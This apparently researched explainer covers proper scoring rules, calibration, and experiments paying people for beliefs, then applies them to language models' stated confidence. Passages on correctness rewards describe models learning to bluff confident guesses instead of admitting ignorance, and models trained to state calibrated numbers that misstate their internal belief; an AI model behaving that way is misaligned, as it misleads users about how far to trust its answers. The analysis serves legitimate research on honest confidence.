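# Proper scoring rules and honest confidence in language models

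## How a proper scoring rule rewards a truthful probability

A proper scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against the outcome, so that forecasters expect their best grade when they state the probability they actually believe. A meteorologist published the best-known rule in 1950 to grade rain forecasts. Economists later used such rules to draw out people's beliefs, and forecasting tournaments use them to rank contestants. Researchers have since applied them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can write "I am 80% sure" as easily as any other words. Developers might make that number truthful by including a scoring rule in the model's instructions or by using the rule as a reward in training. The mathematics guarantees a truthful number under certain conditions, but each of those conditions is open to doubt for language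 models.

A model's stated confidence is the probability it writes out that its own answer is right or that some event will happen. Users need it because the wording of an answer is a weak guide to whether the answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models voiced doubt without being asked in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the answers with no voiced doubt, 40.2% were wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A probability beside each date would have helped the reader decide whether to check it, provided the probability reflected how likely the date was to be right.

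### Three scores and the belief that maximises them

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed a dispute, then more than fifty years old, over how to grade weather forecasts. Under many grading schemes, a forecaster could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. Brier called choosing forecasts this way "playing the system", and he wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do it.

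Write $q$ for the reported probability and $a$ for the outcome, with $a = 1$ if the event happens (or the answer is right) and $a = 0$ if not. A scoring rule is a function $S(q,a)$ that turns the two into a number. A forecaster who believes the event has probability $p$ expects to receive

$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

The rule is proper if, for every belief $p$, no report has a better expected score than $q = p$. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Three strictly proper rules turn up again and again:

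- Brier score: $(q-a)^2$
- Log score: $a\log q + (1-a)\log(1-q)$
- Spherical score: $\dfrac{qa + (1-q)(1-a)}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$

The Brier score is the squared gap between report and outcome, so lower is better, and it needs a minus sign to serve as a reward. (Brier's original version added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure.) The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. There is no lower bound, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then occurs scores minus infinity. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by the length of the vector $(q, 1-q)$, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

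For the Brier score the proof of propriety takes three lines. A forecaster with belief $p$ who reports $q$ expects a loss of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ reflects the event's own uncertainty. It does not contain $q$, so no choice of report can lower it. The other term is the squared distance between report and belief, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The honest report, $q = p$, is therefore the only one that minimizes the expected penalty.

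A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain has an expected Brier loss of 0.21 if they report 0.7, 0.25 if they report 0.9, and 0.30 if they report 1. The table lists these losses alongside those for the other two scores (with natural logarithms) and for two rules that are not strictly proper.

| Report when the belief is 0.7 | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Spherical (higher is better) | Linear (higher is better) | Zero-one (higher is better) |
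|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The linear score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as intuitively appealing but improper. A forecaster who thinks rain is even slightly more likely than not gets the highest expected score by claiming to be certain of it. The zero-one score gives 1 if the outcome falls on the side of 50% that the forecaster favoured. It is proper, because no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper, because every report above 0.5 gets the same score. The zero-one score is better known as accuracy, and several studies of language models as forecasters use it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*,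 warn against using it as the main measure because it is not strictly proper.

A graph of the Brier score shows why all three strictly proper rules work. If we flip the score's sign so that higher is better, an honest forecaster with belief $p$ has an expected score of $-p(1-p)$, which forms a shallow U when plotted against $p$. Any fixed report $q$ has two possible payoffs, one for each outcome, so its expected score is a straight line in $p$. This line touches the U at $p = q$, where the report is honest, and lies below it everywhere else. A forecaster with belief $p$ therefore gets the highest expected score by reporting $p$, because the line for that report is the one that touches the curve at $p$. The same construction gives a strictly proper rule for any strictly convex curve, and Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some irregular cases, every strictly proper rule arises this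 way.

Both rules give the best expected score for a truthful report, but they penalize mistakes differently. Suppose one forecaster believes 0.5 and reports 0.509, while another believes 0.99 and reports 0.999. Under the Brier score, both lose the same small amount in expectation. Under the log score, the second forecaster's expected penalty is about 87 times the first's, because reporting 99.9% understates the remaining risk by a factor of ten. Because of such differences, two proper rules can rank the same pair of flawed forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The log score also has no lower bound, which causes separate problems when it is used as a training reward.

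### Calibration and discrimination

A proper score compresses everything into one number, so researchers usually report two more specific properties next to it. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the claims given 70%, about 70% turn out true. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts claims into groups of similar confidence (commonly ten), takes the gap in each group between the average stated confidence $\bar q_b$ and the share that came true $\bar a_b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

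$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar a_b - \bar q_b \rvert.$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 100 of its answers, of which 70 are correct, and 60% confidence to the other 100, of which 60 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The model above scores about 0.55. If it learned to write 70% wherever it now writes 90%, its ECE would fall to zero but its AUROC would not change, because the ranking of its answers by confidence would stay the same. For comparison,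 the unprompted signs of doubt in *Wrong with Confidence* gave an AUROC of 0.56.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Brier's example used ten rain forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. Someone with no skill at telling one day from another should write 30% every time. Those forecasts would match the frequency of rain exactly but tell the public nothing about any particular day. Paleka and colleagues give a sharper example with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The informed forecaster has worse calibration, because one in five of the 10% claims came true and none of the 0.5% claims did.

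The Brier score gets this case right, and working through it shows how. The uniform forecaster's average loss is 0.0099 and the informed one's is 0.0085. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way to take such a score apart:

$$\text{average loss} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty, 0.0099 here, is the loss from always stating the base rate, and it is the same for every forecaster. The uniform forecaster's loss is exactly this amount. The informed forecaster's loss is 0.0005 higher because of miscalibration and 0.0019 lower because of discrimination. (Discrimination here is measured on the scale of the Brier score. By AUROC, the uniform forecaster scores 0.5 and the informed one 0.98.) A low ECE reported without a measure of discrimination is thus weak evidence that a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

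### Honest and calibrated reports

A stated probability is honest if it matches the probability the forecaster or model actually assigns, whether or not that probability is accurate. Honesty is separate from calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so a forecaster can have either property without the other.

Suppose an engineer believes that each of her designs has a 90% chance of passing inspection, and she reports that probability. If only 70% pass, her reports are honest but badly calibrated. She expects an average Brier loss of 0.09 per design, but her actual average is 0.25. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that no other report would have a lower expected loss given her beliefs.

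Her colleague has the opposite fault. He knows which half of the designs he reviews have a 90% chance of passing and which half have a 50% chance, but he doesn't want to embarrass anyone, so he writes 70% on every form. Every number he writes misstates what he thinks. Yet 70% of the designs pass, so his ECE is zero, and an auditor who checked only frequencies would find nothing wrong. A proper score penalizes him, because his average Brier loss is 0.21 when honest reports would bring it down to 0.17.

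Both cases assume that the forecaster has a belief to compare with its report. This is a substantial assumption for a language model, and testing it requires evidence other than the score, such as measurements of the model's internal activity.

It also matters what $p$ stands for in the proof. When a person decides what to report, $p$ is that person's belief. When a statistician uses a scoring rule to fit a predictor to thousands of recorded outcomes, $p$ is the frequency in the data, and the same inequality shows that the best average score goes to the predictor that reproduces those frequencies. Waghmare and Ziegel present both uses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, who train language models with a Brier term in the reward, define propriety in the second way, by the true probability that an answer is right. (They add that once a model has written its answer,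 the answer is simply right or wrong, and the remaining uncertainty belongs to a predictor with limited information and limited computation.)

Telling a model about a scoring rule relies on the first meaning, while training it on the rule relies on the second. Training might therefore teach an overconfident model to write 70% while whatever internal state functions as its belief stays at 90%. Its reports would then be calibrated but, by the definition above, dishonest.

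### Why a correctness reward favours confident guessing

Language models gain much of their skill in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, a form of training that requires a way to score attempts but no example answers to imitate. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. For each question, the model produces several replies, eight in this paper, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program scores each reply and subtracts the group's average score. The training step then adjusts the model slightly so that replies with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely, and these adjustments accumulate over thousands of questions.

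Suppose a model gives four replies that put the probability of an event at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04. Training then makes the 60% and 80% replies more likely, because their rewards are above the average of −0.30. If the event does not happen, the 40% and 20% replies beat the average by the same amounts. A single outcome therefore always pushes the forecast towards 0% or 100%. Under a proper score, these pushes balance across many similar questions when the reported probability equals the frequency of the event.

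The usual reward for training on mathematics and factual questions is a correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence. If two of eight replies are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right reply gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A reply of "I don't know" also earns 0, so it gets −0.25 too. As long as guesses are sometimes right, training makes admissions of ignorance rarer. Kalai and colleagues give a small theorem showing that abstaining is never the best response when a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam that takes no marks off for errors.

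Most public tests of language models share this flaw. The same researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), again attributes hallucinations partly to accuracy-based evaluations, which reward unwarranted guessing.

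Under this reward, a right answer marked 55% earns the same as one marked 100%, so the reward puts no direct pressure on the stated confidence in either direction. In practice, stated confidence tends to rise. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a correctness reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and afterwards asked it for its confidence. Accuracy had risen from 39.7% to 63.0%, while the ECE was 0.37 and the AUROC 0.50. These figures fit a model that claims near-certainty about everything, since its ECE would be about 1 minus its accuracy, or 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, and the ECE went from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after.

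One remedy is to penalize errors and tell the model the penalty in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. At $t = 0.75$, a mistake loses 3 points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$.

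The Brier score can be derived from this exam. The points are rescaled so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, and a model that states confidence $q$ answers at every threshold $t$ below $q$. Its points are then added up evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Twice the total is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which equals one point for being right, minus the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery credit the general result to Mark Schervish: under mild conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of such threshold decisions. The Brier score weights them all equally. A forecaster who misreports a probability gains nothing at thresholds where the decision stays the same and loses points on average where it changes.

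### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the forecaster tries to get the best expected score, cannot choose which event gets scored, has no other stake in the report, and does not influence the outcome. It also assumes that the score is computed from the true outcome.

People break the first of these assumptions when a contest gives its prize to the top scorer. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who set out to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". Many questions about a coming year depend on one large event, such as an election. A contestant who treats an election with 50% odds as settled, and answers every dependent question accordingly, will score very well half the time and very badly the other half. This lowers their expected score but raises their chance of coming first. If a scoring rule appears only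 in a language model's instructions, the model may not be optimizing its score at all.

The term $p(1-p)$ in the expected penalty is constant only while the event is fixed. It is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance and 0.0099 for one with a 1% chance, so a forecaster who could choose the event would choose one whose outcome is almost certain. A model that rates its own answer does choose the event, because it writes the answer whose correctness it is predicting.

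Even a small outside incentive can outweigh the scoring rule's reward for honesty, because the expected Brier penalty changes little near the honest report. A consultant who believes a project has a 70% chance of success but tells the client 80% loses only 0.01 in expected score, so she does better by exaggerating if a happier client is worth more than that to her. The argument also fails when the forecast can affect the outcome. If a respected analyst says that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The proof holds the probability $p$ constant while the report $q$ varies, but here $p$ depends on $q$.

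Errors in recorded outcomes also change which probability earns the best expected score. Paleka and colleagues point out that prediction markets sometimes settle questions wrongly, and that automated checks against search results have had error rates of 1 to 5%. If 5% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, an event with a true probability of 99% will be recorded as happening about 94% of the time, so a forecaster who knows the error rate gets the best expected score by reporting about 94%.

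## What happened when people were paid by scoring rules

Economists have paid people by scoring rules for decades, and their experiments test the assumption that a forecaster tries to get the best expected score. People can miss that score because they want something else or because they don't see which report would earn it. Economists found a remedy for one obstacle, risk aversion, but later experiments showed that many people still misreported when they could see the payoffs.

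### Risk aversion and payment in chances

Suppose an experimenter pays 100 dollars minus 100 times the Brier score, and a participant believes that an event has a 20% chance of happening. Honestly reporting 20% earns 36 dollars if the event happens and 96 if it does not. Reporting 30% earns 51 or 91. The higher report therefore earns 15 dollars more if the event happens and 5 less if it does not. On average it loses one dollar ($0.2 \times 15 - 0.8 \times 5 = -1$), so someone who cares only about average earnings stays at 20%.

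A risk-averse person values an extra dollar more when they would otherwise have little. The 15 dollars arrive when the participant would have had only 36, while the 5 dollars come out of 96, so the move to 30% can look like a good deal. If $u(x)$ is the value the participant puts on $x$ dollars, the best report is the $q$ that maximizes

$$p\,u\big(100-100(1-q)^2\big) + (1-p)\,u\big(100-100q^2\big).$$

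When $u$ is a straight line, participants do best by reporting what they believe, so $q = p$. When $u$ is the square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much, a participant who believes 20% does best by reporting about 26%. A report of 50% pays 75 dollars whatever happens, so risk-averse participants move their reports towards 50%, whether their beliefs are above or below it. An experimenter who sees a report of 26% cannot tell whether it came from a risk-averse person who believes 20% or a risk-neutral person who believes 26%.

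Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2026, credits the statistician Leonard Savage with two remedies. The experimenter can keep the stakes so small that risk hardly matters, or can pay in chances of winning a prize. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, developed the second idea into a general method. The participant reports $q$. After the outcome, the experimenter computes the Brier score and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the Brier score is below that number, the participant wins a fixed prize, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing. A Brier score of 0.04 therefore wins 96% of the time. Before the outcome is known, the participant's overall chance of winning is one minus the expected Brier loss:

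$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

Since only two payoffs are possible, the participant's expected utility is $u(\text{lose})$ plus the chance of winning times $(u(\text{win}) - u(\text{lose}))$. That difference is positive for anyone who would rather win, so the best report is the one with the highest chance of winning, however the participant feels about risk. A participant who believes the probability is 20% wins with probability 0.84 by reporting 20%, 0.83 by reporting 30%, and 0.75 by reporting 50%.

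Hossain and Okui also extend the proof beyond standard theory to prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities when they weigh their options, provided that losing the lottery does not feel like a gain. But the rule requires participants to combine their belief about the event with the lottery's odds in each case into a single chance of winning. According to Healy, experiments on whether people combine probabilities this way have mostly found that they don't, though scoring rules may be an exception.

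### Experiments that favour the binarized rule

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw how many balls of each colour were in an urn of 100, then reported the chance of drawing a given colour, once under the binarized rule and once under an ordinary Brier payment. The root mean square error was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the Brier payment. More risk-averse students shifted their reports further towards 50% under the Brier payment but not under the binarized rule, as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated companies' earnings from analysts' forecasts. The two rules did equally well, which also fits the theory, because risk aversion should not distort an estimate of the mean when the uncertainty is symmetric.

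The first comparison leaves out 30 of the 306 paid reports, which Hossain and Okui describe as missing or abnormal. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, ran a similar experiment in Melbourne with 120 students and excluded nobody. They also compared separate groups, because students who see both rules may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Among the 72 risk-averse students, the average error was 15 points under the Brier payment and 9 under the binarized rule. Among the other students, the difference between the rules was not significant.

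So there is good reason to think the binarized rule is better than the plain Brier payment. But every participant in both experiments was paid under one formula or the other, so we can't tell from these experiments whether seeing either formula makes people more truthful.

### When students could see the payoffs

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked that question about the binarized rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. A payment scheme is incentive compatible in theory if truth-telling is the best policy for the kind of person the theory describes. Danz and colleagues also wanted schemes to be behaviourally incentive compatible, meaning that real people respond to the incentives as intended. They proposed two weak tests. Information about the incentives should make truthful reports more common, and most people who choose directly among the payoffs should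 pick the one that is best according to the theory.

Truthfulness is normally hard to test because experimenters don't know what a participant believes. Danz and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants the probability they would be asked to report. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, the screen showed the chance of red (2 in 10, for example), and the student reported the chance that the urn was red. A truthful student only had to copy the number. About 60 students took part in each version, for ten rounds, with a prize of 8 dollars. All of them read that their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. The versions differed in what else students learned about the payoffs.

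| Version | What students learned about the payoffs | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the stated chance was not 50% | Of which, towards 50% | Of which, towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Chances of winning for every possible report, and feedback after each round | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3 points | 17.2 points |
| Calculator | The same, plus a tool for computing the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9 points | 16.4 points |
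| Description | How two random draws decide the prize, without any chances of winning | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| No information | Nothing further | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 points | 10.8 points |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | Only the chance of winning earned, after each round | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1 points | 15.4 points |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | The same | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7 points | 27.5 points |

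(The rest of the false reports fell on the wrong side of 50%.)

A report counts as false here if it differs at all from the stated chance, whether through confusion or by choice. The false reports missed by 17 points on average, so most were not misclicks. Only 15% of students with full information copied the stated chance correctly in every round, compared with 50% of those with no information. Yet 70% of the students with full information agreed afterwards that they had always reported their most accurate guess. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), the working-paper version, had already reported the 15% figure and an error rate above 40%, and the published article confirms both.

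The strongest evidence that reports were pulled towards 50% comes from comparing the groups. When the chances were uneven, 28.3% of reports moved towards 50% in the group with full information, compared with 5.8% in the group with no information. Within the full-information group, more reports moved towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme, but the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058).

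Risk aversion does not explain the pull toward 50%. The binarized rule removes its effect in theory, and students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues compare versions of the experiment and attribute 38% of the false reports on uneven chances to the task itself, about 25% to trouble with combining the odds, and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives. These shares are rough because they come from subtracting group averages. The students' comments suggest that some of them reported 50% as insurance, since it wins 75% of the time whichever urn the computer has chosen. One student wrote that "leaving each chance at 75 percent was my best chance" of making money. But when the stated chance of red was 20%, reporting 20% would have won 84% of the time.

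In the feedback version, students began with no information about the payoffs and after each round saw the chance of winning that their guess had earned. False reports by the same students rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues read this as more evidence of centre bias, but the breakdown in the table fits that reading poorly. On the uneven chances, false reports rose by about 21 points, of which moves towards 50% account for 6 and moves towards the nearer extreme account for 12. The feedback version supports the claim that learning about the payoffs made students less truthful, but it is much weaker evidence about the direction of their false reports.

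Copying a number from a screen is an odd test of belief elicitation, and incentives might help more when people have to think. The students also updated their guesses after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn, which provides some evidence on this. When the correct answer was far from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of guesses made with full information about the incentives were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of those made with none.

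In a further experiment, 142 students estimated how likely they were to rank first in a group on an arithmetic task. Without payoff information, men put their chances 15 points higher than equally accomplished women, consistent with an earlier study of gender and competition. With payoff information, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who had shown everyone the payoffs would have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

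In the second test, Danz and colleagues did not mention beliefs. They offered 162 students eleven pairs of lottery tickets, with the same odds of winning that the binarized rule gives for reports of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue one, and students knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% (or 30%, in a second question). When the probability was 20%, half of the students chose a pair with more even odds than the best one, and another fifth chose a more lopsided pair, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When it was 30%, at most 43% did. Nobody had told these students which choice was best, so their choices show how people respond to the payoffs alone.

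### How little a small misreport costs

A 10-point misreport in the Pittsburgh experiment lowered the chance of winning $8 by one percentage point, worth 8 cents. Each guess had only a one-in-fifteen chance of counting for payment, so the expected cost was about half a cent. By the same calculation, reporting 50% instead of 20% cost about 5 cents. But the odds shown on the screen made misreporting more tempting. When the stated chance was 20%, moving the slider from 20% to 30% raised the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn was red, and lowered it only from 96% to 91% if the urn was blue.

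A different proper rule would not remove the temptation. Healy shows this by asking what happens when a truthful forecaster changes the report very slightly. Truth can be the best report only if the expected gain and the expected loss cancel out:

$$p\,S'(p,1) + (1-p)\,S'(p,0) = 0,$$

where $S'$ is the rate at which the score changes with the report. At a belief of 20%, a slight upward shift must therefore gain four times as much if the event happens as it loses if the event does not. At 1% the ratio is 99 to 1. Every smooth proper rule offers this lopsided trade.

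Changing the scoring formula also does little to increase the small expected loss from misreporting. That loss is larger where the convex curve of honest forecasters' expected scores bends more sharply. If the score is a chance of winning a fixed prize, the curve's slope can only run from −1 to 1, which limits the total bending. The Brier formula spreads this bending evenly over all beliefs, and Healy proves that no other rule of this kind has a stronger incentive at its weakest point. A designer could increase the penalty for misreports near 1%, but only by reducing it for other beliefs. A larger prize, however, increases the expected loss in proportion to its size.

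People are also unlikely to learn by trial and error that misreporting lowers their chance of winning. When the stated chance is 20%, reporting 30% instead raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points if the event happens and lowers it by 5 if it doesn't. The average change is −1 point per round, with a standard deviation of 8. The students played ten rounds, but it would take about 250 for the average loss to reach two standard errors.

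One response, suggested by Danz and colleagues, is to ask coarser questions with starker payoffs, such as which outcome is most likely or whether a probability is above some cutoff. This can make it easier to see how much a wrong answer costs, but the experimenter learns only a range.

### Replications and comparisons with unpaid reports

Replication attempts have produced little evidence from new participants. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the centre bias by reanalysing the original data. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but it doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a study that would have tested this on 140 people at a conference, but it ended with eight participants, and the registry lists no results.

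Danz and colleagues did find a similar effect with the ordinary Brier payment. In an online experiment with 60 students per group, giving participants information about the payoffs raised the share of false reports on uneven chances from 25.6% to 39.2%. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review of the experimental literature, concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

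Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, which compared the binarized rule, a second paid method, and simply asking people what they believed without paying them for accuracy. The second method, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, uses a random number $r$ between 0 and 1. If $r$ is below the reported probability, the participant wins a prize when the event happens. Otherwise, the participant wins the prize with probability $r$. Reporting truthfully is best because a false report sometimes leaves the participant with the worse of the two bets.

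The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than simply asking people. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method also reduced accuracy, though by less. Both paid methods took more time and effort. Participants who were better at reasoning about probability made fewer errors under BDM but not under the binarized rule. According to a summary on the 190 Research Blog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who found BDM difficult often worked harder at it and became more accurate, which did not happen with the binarized rule.

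Older studies found more benefit from incentives. Danz and colleagues cite experiments in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and paid reports were better than unpaid ones. The economists Healy and Kagel list more mixed results in their lecture slides. According to the slides, Armantier and Treich (2013) found that a Brier payment works better than no payment, while Offerman and Sonnemans (2004) found no difference.

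These results may conflict less than they seem to. A paid condition often combines money, an assurance that honesty pays, and a detailed account of the payoffs. In the main Pittsburgh comparison, everyone had 8 dollars at stake and received the same assurance, and the detailed account made answers less truthful. The most truthful students took the experimenters' word that accuracy was the best policy, and only one of the 60 asked to see the payment rule. Payment may well help people take a question seriously, even if explaining the exact formula makes their answers worse.

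### From students to language models

A language model whose instructions describe a scoring rule is in roughly the same position as the students with full information. It has to work out which report gives the best expected score and then act on it. It might combine the odds incorrectly, or it might have learned from human writing to report 50% when unsure, but experiments on people cannot show whether it does either. Risk aversion about money has no obvious counterpart in a model that isn't paid for its score. The Pittsburgh results also suggest that tests of scoring rules in prompts should include a control prompt that promises a reward for accuracy but leaves out the formula. Without it, a researcher could attribute an improvement to the formula when it came from the request for accuracy.

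Training on a scoring rule removes several of these obstacles. The model does not need to understand the rule, because training uses only the rewards. Risk aversion need not distort the reports either. If developers use the Brier score as the reward and the updates follow its average, a loss of 0.64 counts sixteen times as much as a loss of 0.04. The pull towards 50% would return if developers first transformed the score to give large losses disproportionate weight, for example by squaring each loss, because the transformation would have the same effect as a risk-averse person's $u$.

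Small misreports reduce a language model's reward as little as they reduced people's payments. For an event with a 20% chance, reports of 20% and 30% differ by only 0.01 in average reward, while the reward for the honest report varies by 0.6 depending on the outcome. Training on thousands of questions can pick up a difference that a student would never notice in ten rounds, provided that nothing else in the reward favours the 30% report by more than 0.01.

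## Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

An experimenter can promise a student 8 dollars for an accurate report and then pay it, but a developer who tells a language model that squared error will decide its score has no comparable reward to give. The developer usually computes the score after the conversation has ended, and the result doesn't change the model. The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy under a proper scoring rule assumes that the forecaster picks the report with the best expected score. It isn't obvious why a model would do that for a score without consequences.

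Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They argue that experiments on people can assume participants prefer more money to less, but that assuming a particular goal for a language model is much harder to justify. They also consider it difficult to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulated task. Their tests of whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities therefore assume nothing about the model's goals.

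But the proof applies to any forecaster that behaves as if it wanted a good score, even if it isn't paid, and training could produce that behaviour. Language models learn from text in which students guess freely when an exam has no penalty for errors and leave blanks when it has one. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit if training prompts often state the scoring rule that the developer uses as the reward.

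A sentence about scoring can change what a model does. Kalai and colleagues put the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the model declined to answer 63.2% of the questions. When the prompt attached no penalty to errors and told the model never to abstain, it declined 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%. However, the model may have just followed the instruction never to abstain, without weighing any reward. To find out whether a model is responding to the scoring rule or to such an instruction, a researcher has to keep the wording fixed and change only the formula or a number in it.

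### A squared-error notice on clinical questions

Yamin and colleagues compared two prompts that describe a patient and ask for the probability of a condition, such as structural heart disease or diabetes. Only the second opens with a notice that mean squared error (the Brier score) will determine the model's loss, explains the formula, and asks for the model's best estimate. They used 200 cases from each of four medical datasets and repeated each question five times.

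A model's answers vary between repeats of the same prompt. The table compares this variation with the typical (root mean square) gap between the two prompts, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Standard deviation between repeats | Gap between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 points | 10.8 points |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 points | 7.0 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 points | 9.5 points |
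| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 points | 21.8 points |

If the notice had no effect, two independent reports would typically differ by about 1.4 times the standard deviation. Llama's gap is about 1.6 times that difference, while the other three models' gaps are smaller than chance alone would suggest. GPT-5's gap at high reasoning is smaller than even the standard deviation, which independent draws would not produce on average, so the two columns may measure variation slightly differently. Llama's reports changed most on the diabetes questions, where they moved by 25 points although its repeats varied by only 4.

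These figures measure how far the reports moved, not whether they became more honest. A model that was already honest would not change its reports, and neither would a model that ignored the notice. If the notice left Llama's beliefs unchanged, at least one of its two sets of reports must misstate them, but the comparison cannot show which. Llama may also have reacted to the request for a best estimate rather than to the formula.

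Comparing two scoring formulas would be a sharper test. Yamin and colleagues also wrote a notice telling the model it would be scored by absolute error, under which a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%. A model that responds to the formula should give more extreme numbers under this notice than under the squared-error one, while a model that responds only to the mention of grading should give similar numbers under both. The paper's table of prompt comparisons covers only squared error.

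### How a penalty implies a threshold

A model's response to a stated rule is easier to interpret when the model has to decide whether to answer, because the rule then implies a definite cutoff. Under the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is $(p-t)/(1-t)$, so it should answer only if $p$ is above the threshold $t$. At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$. A model that is 70% sure should abstain, because its expected score from answering is $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$.

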